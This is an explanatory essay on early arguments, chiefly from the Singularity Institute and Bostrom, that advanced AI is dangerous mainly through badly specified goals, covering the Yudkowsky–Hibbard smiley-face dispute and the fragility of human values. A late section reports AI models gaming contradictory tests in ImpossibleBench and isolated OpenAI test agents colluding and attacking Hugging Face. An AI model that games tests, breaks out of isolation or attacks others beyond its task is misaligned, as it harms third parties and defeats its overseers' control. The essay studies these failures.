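# Early arguments that badly specified goals, not malicious people, are the main danger from advanced AI

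## What people feared from AI around 2000, and who disagreed

Between about 2001 and 2013, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, and a few writers close to it argued that advanced AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because well-meaning builders would fail to give it the goals they intended. They considered this a greater danger than malicious people building or seizing such an AI.

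A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, an idea the British mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. An *accident* is harm from an AI that nobody intended, including harm that could kill everyone. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI to cause harm, either by a *hostile builder*, who creates the AI to harm or dominate others, or by a *hostile user*, who uses someone else's AI to do harm.

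### Rebellious machines and destructive people

Most people in 2000 knew the idea of dangerous AI from films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999), machines hold humans captive. Such stories usually involve a rebellion in which robots reject the sensible rules their makers gave them.

A more sober fear was that people would use powerful technology for mass destruction. The best-known statement of it came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). All three could produce things that copy themselves. Joy pointed out that one self-copying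 robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Joy then compared these technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale facilities. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor big plants, so knowledge alone might be enough to use them. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared above all the power it would give "extreme individuals". He did not trust defensive shields, which he thought either could not be built in time or would be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States'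 decision to give up biological weapons. The Singularity Institute rejected this proposal.

Joy mostly relayed other people's worries about AI itself. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and soon afterwards for a robot species. Joy took from the roboticist Hans Moravec the idea that superior robots would outbid people for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He also quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski imagined that people might drift into such dependence on machines' decisions that switching the machines off would amount to suicide, or that a tiny elite might keep control of the machines and find that it no longer needed anybody else. The quotation caught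 the attention of the press, and The Register (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on it when Joy's main subject was destructive self-replication.

Joy worried about accidents as well as malice. He wrote of "accidents and abuses" together, and he took seriously the possibility that a laboratory accident could release self-copying nanomachines that consume all living matter, the "gray goo" scenario. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he remarked that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things, which is close to what the Institute would say. But in the accidents he described in detail, something escapes from the laboratory. He did not discuss a machine that does harm by competently and completely carrying out a goal that its makers chose badly.

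### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Enthusiasts used "Singularity" to mean the moment when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive and transform the world. Some of them were already discussing superintelligent AI, human enhancement and threats to humanity's survival on SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), an e-mail list that had carried its first message on 6 February 2000.

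MIRI, as the Institute has called itself since 2013, says its founders' goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". They did not set out to warn anyone. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on an independent wiki, lists a somewhat different purpose from the Institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The Institute used "Friendly", with a capital letter, to mean an advanced AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them.

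The two statements of purpose conflict less than they appear to, because the founders at first assumed that a mind more intelligent than a human one would also be more moral. Anyone who believes that has good reason to build AI quickly and can sincerely promise a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption in stages. By the middle of 2001 he had recognised that friendliness had to be designed deliberately, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described an architecture meant to produce it, but he did not slow down. In a blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he dated the real break to late 2002, when he worked out what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done if anyone had built them. Until then, he wrote, he had believed that if humanity survived long enough to create a superintelligence, the result would be "too smart to be corrupted or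 lost". Even after he accepted that friendliness was a problem, he had not seen failure as a real possibility. When he did, he concluded that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a superintelligence safely.

This is one man's recollection from six years after the event, and it may make his change of mind look neater than it was, but the outline agrees with other evidence. The concern was in print by 2001, a year or more before it changed anyone's plans, and MIRI places the Institute's turn towards the problem between 2000 and 2003.

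Yudkowsky had been the kind of careless builder described in the argument that followed. He had wanted to benefit humanity and had planned to write the code himself. He concluded from the experience that someone could follow the rules of science, be "a nice person", and still get everybody killed.

The argument then spread more through essays and blogs than through journals. In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog associated with the economist Robin Hanson, who became one of his most persistent critics on AI. Yudkowsky's posts there covered human reasoning, decision theory and morality as well as AI, and they led in 2009 to LessWrong, a community blog where much of the later debate took place. The Institute also organised an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University and agreed to change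 its own name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the following month (MIRI, 2013).

### Bostrom's list of 2002

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, reached a similar view of AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used the term "existential risks" for dangers that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted them into four groups, one of which, "bangs", covers relatively sudden extinctions, whether accidental or deliberate. He listed eleven bangs, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction.

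| Rank | Risk | How the disaster would begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | A malicious person or state releases destructive self-copying machines |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | War, by intention or by accident |
| 3 | The world is a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down | A decision outside human control |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers give it the wrong goals by mistake |
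| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic", or careless research |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Self-copying machines escape or go wrong |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Unknown |
| 8 | Physics disasters | An experiment has an effect that theory did not predict |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Natural causes |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Natural causes |
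| 11 | Runaway global warming | Greenhouse gases set off a self-reinforcing process |

Bostrom's list includes nanotechnology twice, once for malice and once for error, and ranks malice five places higher. Superintelligence appears once, under error. Bostrom wrote that its makers "might make a mistake" by promoting a subgoal to supreme goal. In his example, someone tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

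He gave reasons for putting malice first with nanotechnology. Careful engineers can guard against accidents by avoiding self-copying designs, making the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature, keeping them in sealed environments, or arranging that almost any mutation disables them. These precautions don't restrain someone who wants to cause destruction, and a destructive nanomachine looked considerably easier to design than a defence against it. The entry on superintelligence lists no comparable precautions.

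The ranking supports only tentative conclusions. Bostrom described it as a basis for discussion, not a set of firm assertions. He gave no probabilities for individual entries, though he thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He also warned that deliberate acts and accidents can combine, as when states build nuclear arsenals and keep them on hair-trigger alert, creating a risk of accidental war.

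Bostrom also saw a danger in people deliberately misusing superintelligence. Among the "shrieks", his name for futures that realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, he included both a flawed superintelligence and a repressive world government. He suggested that a small group might establish such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could select its goals. The harm would then come from what the group wanted, since the machine would do as its owners intended. So the list shows where Bostrom thought AI was most likely to cause sudden extinction, but not that he thought the owners of an AI were harmless.

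Bostrom argued that the film version came so easily to mind because people meet most of their possible futures in fiction, which favours whatever makes a good plot. Heroes fighting off robot warriors make a more popular film than sudden extinction without warning. He called this "good-story bias" and advised readers to shift some belief towards the duller possibilities. That is a sensible correction, but it isn't evidence for any particular dull possibility.

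Bostrom disagreed with Joy about what to do. He doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. In 2002 he feared a badly programmed superintelligence, but he still wanted superintelligence early because it could help people survive other dangers, such as nanotechnology.

### The later labels, and two separate denials

"Accident" and "misuse" became standard labels for AI risks only later. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used "accident" for unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a poorly designed AI system, and they included choosing the wrong objective among the causes. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, surveyed how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that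 the two labels left out what they called structural risks. AI can change the incentives and pressures that people face, which may lead to harm even when nobody misuses a system and no system goes wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also divides risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions, so that category is the closest to what the Institute feared. "Malfunction" is an awkward word for it, though, because Bostrom's solar-system calculator never breaks down and may do its arithmetic perfectly. The gradual dependence that Kaczynski described would belong under systemic risks.

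The Institute's thesis is that the danger is neither a malicious machine nor mainly malicious people, and these two claims need different support. The first is about how AI systems come to act as they do, and someone could defend it without knowing anything about politics or crime. The second is a comparison that depends on how many careless and how many hostile builders there are likely to be, how capable each group is, and whether a hostile builder could make a superintelligence serve him at all. Even if the second claim is true, misuse could still do great harm.

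Someone can consistently believe that an AI would have no ill will of its own and that malicious people are still the main danger. The more an AI resembles a tool, the more natural it is to ask who is using it. Joy feared self-copying nanomachines largely because of the people who might release them, though the machines themselves have no motives.

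## Choosing the wrong goal and failing to build in the right one

People who give an AI a goal have to decide what the system should pursue and then get the finished system to pursue it. *Goal specification* covers both tasks, and the Singularity Institute thought that decent, competent people could fail at either. Its main text on how they might fail is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković and published by Oxford University Press in 2008.

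Yudkowsky wrote about AIs as *optimisation processes*, meaning systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. He tried to avoid asking what an AI would "want", because the word leads readers to imagine a person. In his example, a passenger being driven to the airport in a strange city can't predict any of the turns the driver will take, but can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport. The builders of a powerful AI would be in a similar position. They could not foresee its individual actions, just as programmers can't predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do. They could know in advance only the outcome it would steer towards, so that outcome had to be the right one.

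He then described two ways of getting it wrong. In a *philosophical failure*, the builders try to build the wrong thing, so they would help nobody even if they succeeded. In a *technical failure*, the builders misunderstand their own code, so the system does not work the way they think it does. He called these "informal fuzzy categories" and added that one project could fail in both ways.

### Communism, tanks and smiling faces

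Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who sets an AI to bring about communism. Many late nineteenth-century advocates of communism were honest and intelligent. They expected workers to be happier, work shorter hours and own more, and they could not yet learn from the Soviet Union. The programmer means equally well, and the AI does exactly what he tells it. A libertarian programmer could make the same mistake.

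Support for communism combines a value judgement with a factual belief. The value judgement is that a world of happier, less overworked people would be better than the present one, and the factual belief is that communism would produce it. A capable AI ought to be able to correct factual beliefs. An AI built before Copernicus could have learned that the Sun doesn't circle the Earth, even though its programmers believed it did. But a programmer who makes communism itself the goal has built his factual belief into the goal, where the AI will never re-examine it. Even if the AI discovers that communism makes people miserable, it will keep pursuing communism, because nobody gave it the goal of making people happy.

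That is a good reason not to program in a policy when one cares about its results, but it leaves open how to program in the results. Someone who makes happiness the goal must still define happiness, and the Institute would argue that no short description captures what people care about.

To illustrate technical failure, Yudkowsky told a story about the United States Army, which supposedly wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each until it sorted them correctly, and it then classified the remaining 100 without error. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to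 distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

The story is apocryphal, and Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that he could not find a first-hand report. He used it again in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of the chapter. The philosopher Colin Allen, who wrote a commentary on that version, remembered hearing the story more than twenty-five years earlier. The story is therefore not evidence that such failures are common, but it shows how careful people could suffer one. In the story, the researchers held back half their photographs to catch a network that had only memorised its examples, but the check failed because those photographs had the same flaw as the others.

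Yudkowsky next imagined builders who train a network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones and then use its output to define an AI's goal. While the AI is weak, it can get more smiles only by doing things that please people, so it seems to work as intended. Later it becomes superintelligent and can build things atom by atom. If the network also classifies a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, the AI can produce such pictures far more easily than happy people, and it might fill the galaxy with them. Yudkowsky posed this as a question and did not claim that every such network would make the mistake.

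In the tank story, the Pentagon tested the network before relying on it. Builders of the smile-seeking AI would have no comparable chance, because they would test it while it was weaker than they were, and the behaviour they needed to know about would begin when its own growth had made it stronger.

Yudkowsky argued that intelligence alone would not make an AI do what its makers had meant, because its code is what makes it act, not a set of orders that it can read over and hand back if they look wrong. Someone might write code that seeks out the programmers' real meaning, which programmers jokingly call a "Do What I Mean" instruction, but that code has to be correct too. If it defined success as the programmers' satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied.

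Yudkowsky thought builders would overlook such problems because they would expect success without knowing why. Civil engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design they understand well enough to know it will. Alchemists expected to turn lead into gold but could not explain why their process should work. An AI researcher who combines methods that happen to work and assumes the result will be friendly is closer to the alchemist. Yudkowsky wrote that ignorance is not deadly in itself, as long as people know they are ignorant.

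The two kinds of failure are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Suppose the smile network counts as a smile exactly what its builders would count, so that drawings no longer qualify. The AI might still fix every human face in a permanent grin. If the builders wanted smiles, the AI did what they intended, and they intended something foolish. If they wanted happiness and thought they had built a happiness detector, the AI did not work the way they believed. Its behavior is the same in both cases. The same difficulty arises with the communist programmer, who got the communism he wanted but wanted it because he expected it to make people happy. By that standard, his machine also failed to do what he thought it would.

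The label therefore depends on whether one judges the machine by its builders' immediate aim or by their reason for pursuing that aim. Yudkowsky came close to admitting this when he wrote that the border between the categories was thin and blamed the communist programmer's philosophical failure on a lack of technical knowledge. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. More varied photographs would have exposed the fault in the tank network, but testing doesn't help builders who approve of a bad result when they see it.

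In his commentary on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Allen compared the two warnings to the stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which is hard to fault but of no practical use. He wanted to know which engineering methods would lead to which failures, since a machine that reasons from explicit principles might go wrong differently from one that learns from the bottom up. His objection also applies to the Institute's larger thesis. The examples establish that well-meaning builders could fail in these ways, but the likelihood of failure must depend on the methods they use, and nobody knew in 2006 what those would be.

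### How the estimate of difficulty changed

In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected friendliness to add little to the work of creating an AI. According to Alex_Altair's wiki page *Creating Friendly AI*, which summarises the Institute's 2001 book of nearly the same name, the book estimated that the programming effort required for friendliness "should be small relative to" the effort of creating AI in general.

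Yudkowsky's proposed design explains some of this optimism. His AI would treat the goals its programmers gave it as hypotheses about what friendliness is, rather than as correct by definition. It would revise them as evidence came in, including what the programmers told it and what it learned about the causes of their moral beliefs. It could then notice and correct a programmer's mistake, as a good observer can with a faulty thermometer reading. As Alex_Altair summarises the claim, such an AI could overcome errors in its stated goals, in the structure of its goal system and even in the philosophy behind them.

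In the 2001 book, Yudkowsky also discussed an AI that someone asks to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, with the same result as in Bostrom's example of the solar-system calculator. At the time, he thought he could probably answer the objection raised by this story. He pointed out that the story shocks people only because they can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. They make that judgement with complicated mental machinery, and if builders could create an AI that fully understood this machinery, they might not need to compromise on its design.

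Three years later, Yudkowsky saw the problem as much harder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he divided the work into three problems and ranked them by theoretical difficulty. He considered it relatively straightforward to keep a well-specified goal intact while an AI modifies itself. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and he suggested that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought further. The hardest problem was to design a framework for goals "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

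Yudkowsky gave two examples of failing to build in the intended goal. Builders might press a reward button whenever the AI pleases its users, and the AI might then tile the solar system with ever-larger computer representations of its total reward. Or they might train it to make humans smile, and it might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. In the 2006 chapter's terms, both are technical failures, whereas choosing the wrong thing for the AI to do is a philosophical failure. So by 2004 Yudkowsky considered building in a goal harder than choosing a good one, though he thought people could fail at either. He argued that they would fail less often at choosing a nice task only because they had to solve all the other problems first.

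He also thought that faster computers would make the problem worse. With enough computing power, people can build an AI by trial and error without understanding it, but that power doesn't help them make it Friendly. A project could therefore build an AI long before anyone was ready to make it Friendly.

The estimate changed because Yudkowsky's opinion of his own designs had changed. It was not based on an experiment, since nobody had an advanced AI to test in 2001 or 2004. In an e-mail of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the 2001 book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a passage that rederived a standard result. Having been wrong is a good reason to become more cautious, but such a large change in three years also suggests that neither estimate had much to support it.

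### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

Yudkowsky's smiley faces were a reply to a real proposal. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) had suggested making machines safe by giving them love for human beings. Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published it in his column in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical for the computer graphics profession. The column normally dealt with visualisation.

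Hibbard began by rejecting the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which order robots not to harm people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to shape what the machine valued. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate emotions. Human happiness would reinforce the machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that earns reward.

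Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's goal to a single number such as average human happiness, because that might reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also warned against machines that wanted human company, since people sometimes prefer to be alone, and against giving machines any interests of their own. He shared Joy's doubt that anyone could ban intelligent machines, but he expected the public to support a law requiring the machines to love everybody.

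Hibbard's argument with Yudkowsky had started on the SL4 e-mail list by May 2003. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a machine that sought happy human expressions. He added that the scheme would appear to work until the machine was physically able to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied the next day that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world.

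The draft chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006 used a passage from Hibbard's column as its example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard wrote that engineers could train even simple networks to recognise the difference. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one kind of neural network that Hibbard had never proposed.

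In an e-mail of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that more intelligence in the network would not have helped. Even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned to recognise cloudy days from the Army's photographs. That result looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the researchers wanted. The AI's training also could not cover the cases that mattered. A young AI can't make microscopic faces, so nobody would think to show it that they don't count, and once it can make them, it is too late to correct it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had spent some years judging "stupidity" by how far a result fell from his own goals. His treatment of the Riemann Hypothesis story in 2001 looks like an example of that habit.

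Yudkowsky gave a better answer six days later. He now explicitly agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile. But it only has to find a difference between two pictures to tell them apart, and deciding which of them counts as a smile takes a rule that the pictures don't contain. Suppose the training examples are smiles, which count, and dogs, cats and boats, which don't. The AI later encounters galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. A rule that includes the smiley faces and a rule that excludes them fit the training examples equally well.

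Training examples only weakly constrain which rule a network learns. If pictures are 256 pixels on each side and every pixel is either black or white, each picture has 65,536 pixels and there are N = 2^65,536 possible pictures. There are then 2^N possible rules for labelling every picture yes or no. Labelling 100 different training pictures eliminates every rule that gets any of them wrong and leaves 2^(N − 100). For any new picture, exactly half the remaining rules give yes and half give no, so the examples alone don't determine the answer. The answer depends on the learning method, which favours some rules over others, and a larger network may favour the wrong ones just as strongly.

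Hibbard replied on 15 June that people nevertheless agree on most classifications, which is how they understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if its training rewarded agreement with people, and that few things are more widely agreed than that a microscopic smiley face is not a human being. Since 2004 he had wanted the machine to keep learning what happiness was from people's agreement, and he now repudiated his earlier, hard-wired version. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on his 2001 column.

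Yudkowsky had already rejected the newer proposal in his message of 12 June. He argued that an AI whose goal depended on people's agreement could satisfy that goal with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", just as it could have satisfied the old goal with tiny faces.

Hibbard was right that an intelligent machine could learn what people mean by "human" and "smile". He also reasonably asked why one part of the machine should stay crude while the rest became superintelligent. His 2001 design had this flaw because it hard-wired the smile-recogniser early, but other designs need not. Yudkowsky had the better argument on the central point. A machine can know exactly what its builders meant and still act on a different rule that it acquired in training. Hibbard's answer assumed that the builders had already succeeded in making agreement with people the machine's actual goal, which was the point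 in dispute.

In September 2012, Hibbard acknowledged a mistake, though not the one Yudkowsky had alleged. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses the later form of his idea, in which an AI learns to recognise people's "long-term life satisfaction" and tries to provide it. Hibbard conceded that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong and now considered it moot.

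The mistake Hibbard conceded is harder to fix than the one he denied. Better recognition would not help, because his AI already recognises people and their satisfaction correctly. A more intelligent machine would presumably find more ways to alter people. The 2006 chapter describes nearly the same case, in which a superintelligence rewrites its programmers' brains to make them satisfied with its code. The two men spent most of their time on the smiley faces, although this example was stronger.

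### Reward hacking and the attack on Hugging Face

Neither man could test his view in 2006, when no machine could follow complicated instructions in ordinary language. By 2025 AI models could, so researchers could observe what the models did when an instruction conflicted with a measure of success. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for scoring well on the measure in a way its designers did not intend.

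Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave AI models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written description of what the program should do. They made these by altering the tests in existing tasks, in one version by changing the expected result of a single test. A model could pass only by violating the description. On the tasks in that version that came from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time.

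GPT-5 had the description in plain English and was generally good at following such descriptions, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for most of those passes. Hibbard had expected intelligence to correct for differences between what people measure and what they mean, but in this experiment it often did not. It is less clear what the model was pursuing. A human programmer whose employer's tests contradicted the instructions might also conclude that the tests are what matters. Models cheated less when the researchers hid the tests or gave them a way to stop and report the contradiction, so part of the behaviour came from how the researchers had set up the task.

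A much more serious case followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that a large group of its own agents had likely carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

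METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring system worked, not stealing the answers.

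OpenAI wanted to measure what its agents could do and did not intend them to attack another company, so the attack was an accident in the sense defined earlier. It was also a technical failure, because the agents did not behave as OpenAI expected. The motive METR reported involved no ill will towards Hugging Face, which fits the Institute's claim that an AI can do harm without malice in the machine or its builders. However, METR said only that the agents "seemed" to have this motive. Investigators have to infer an agent's motive from its actions and recorded reasoning, and the recorded reasoning may be incomplete.

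The incident is weaker evidence that accidents are a greater danger than misuse. OpenAI was running a hacking test, so the agents already had the skill to break into computers and a task that called for it. A criminal with the same agents could have attacked Hugging Face deliberately.

The attack on Hugging Face also fell far short of human extinction. Hugging Face made the attack public within days, and OpenAI could still trace it to its own agents and act against them. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI is too powerful for anyone to correct and keeps pursuing its mistaken goal across the galaxy. The July attack and the programming experiment provide no evidence that an AI will become that powerful, but they do count against the claim that an AI clever enough to understand its instructions can be relied on to follow them.

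## Why human values are hard to specify

Anyone who writes down a goal for an AI may leave something out. The Singularity Institute expected even careful, well-meaning builders to do this, because it thought what people care about can't be compressed into a short rule. It called this claim the *complexity of value*.

Omissions are not always disastrous, so the Institute needed a second claim to show that these would be. It claimed that value is *fragile*, meaning that losing one component can destroy most of the worth of the outcome, not just that component's share. Neither complexity nor fragility implies the other. Forgetting one item on a long, complex shopping list loses only that item, while one missing digit makes even a simple four-digit code useless.

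### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007), Yudkowsky imagined a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. Nobody is near enough to help, but the person has an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The device has no mind and does not understand English.

The user sets how likely the device is to reset time after each possible outcome. If it resets 99 per cent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of the time when it lands tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the device multiplies the ordinary chance of each outcome by the chance that it does not reset after it, then rescales the results to add up to one.

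The user holds up a photograph of the mother, has the device's scanners identify her body, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her dead body high into the air, quickly carrying it away from the centre. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it is set to make any future in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him.

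The user could forbid explosions and try again, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new prohibition rules out only one bad route. Yudkowsky compared adding prohibitions to programming a computer to play chess by writing down a move for every possible position. The user had never memorised a rule against blowing up a building with one's mother inside. He would have worked it out by imagining the explosion, foreseeing her death and not wanting it, none of which the device can do.

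The wish left out much besides her survival. The user would prefer that she come out unburned, and that a fireman lead her out rather than a purple monster seize her. He would accept the death of the family dog if that were needed to save her, but would prefer to avoid it. Yudkowsky also raised harder questions, such as whether it would be acceptable for a convicted murderer to die so that she could live, and whether it matters if the murderer dies trying to save her. People have opinions about such cases, but nobody would think to include them all in a wish about a fire.

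Yudkowsky measured complexity by the length of the shortest complete description, which computer scientists call *Kolmogorov complexity*. A brain is finite, so some finite description would cover every judgement its owner would make, though it could be very long. He concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe. He exempted genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, so the claim doesn't apply to a thermostat or a lift.

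The explosion is less inevitable under the device's own rules than the story makes it seem. Suppose, for illustration, that firemen ordinarily have a one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing the mother out, and the gas main has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her out. If the user asks only that she be somewhere outside within twenty minutes, the device treats both outcomes the same, and a rescue remains 10,000 times likelier than an explosion. The explosion becomes likelier only if the device lets it stand more than 10,000 times as often as a rescue. That can happen when the setting rewards extra distance steeply and without limit, as it did in the story. The disaster therefore requires strong pressure to maximise a badly chosen goal, not just the bad choice of goal.

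Yudkowsky also argued that AI developers would overlook the danger because people don't search among plans they would find appalling. Someone asked to get a person's mother out of a building, for example, never considers blowing it up. He saw the same mistake in some early biologists, who argued that natural selection favouring small populations would lead animals to restrain their own breeding. They had thought only of the solution they would have chosen themselves. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

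Builders who know this might try to write out everything they value first. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, both of the Institute, argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that the builders would do this badly. They imagined a genie that asks for a consistent set of moral principles and will enforce them exactly throughout the universe. If somebody tells it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever.

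Muehlhauser and Helm also drew on psychology to argue that people have limited knowledge of their own values. In one experiment they described, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women, asked which face they found more attractive, and then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the men did not notice the switch and went on to explain why they preferred that face. This shows that people can be wrong about their reasons for a minor choice. It is weaker evidence that they are wrong about what matters most to them, such as their mother's survival, but if value is fragile, a builder has to get the minor things right too.

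### What one missing value can cost

Yudkowsky made the second claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shaped it inherited human morals in detail, along with "metamorals", his term for the standards by which people revise their morals. He said he would welcome a future very unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thought such a galaxy would come about only if something that valued it worked to create it.

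Yudkowsky gave three examples of a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one. A mind without boredom may find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery, love or friendship, but doesn't care whether the feeling is true, will produce the feelings without any discoveries, lovers or friends. The third mind values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He admitted that he did not know whether the third case was possible, because consciousness still confused him. Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom*, he had put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

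Yudkowsky claimed that more than one possible blow would shatter all value, but he also wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", a limit that summaries often omit. For example, a future without humour or music might be poorer but still well worth having. In 2013 he compared the problem to dialling a ten-digit telephone number, where getting nine digits right does not reach a person who is 90 per cent the right one. This comparison is stronger than his claim, because every digit of a telephone number is essential.

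*Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), which Yudkowsky wrote for a conference on artificial general intelligence, presented both claims to AI researchers. He had found that people new to the problem often proposed a single moral value they thought was enough, or said nobody should constrain an AI at all. He answered the second group that a future without human values would be worthless even to researchers who saw their own values as cosmopolitan, not tied to humanity. Anyone who hopes an AI will create something wonderful is already judging the result by a human standard.

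One objection is that boredom is useful, so any capable mind would acquire it. An AI that wants to do science or build spaceships must try new things or get stuck. Yudkowsky replied that usefulness explains only some exploration. An efficient AI would search for better options only while it was likely to find them, then keep using the best one it had found. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful habit into a feeling. This answers the claim that every mind would share human boredom, but it leaves open how much variety an efficient AI would produce while searching.

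Robin Hanson had read the whole series of posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that people judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them, so of course the path looks fortunate.

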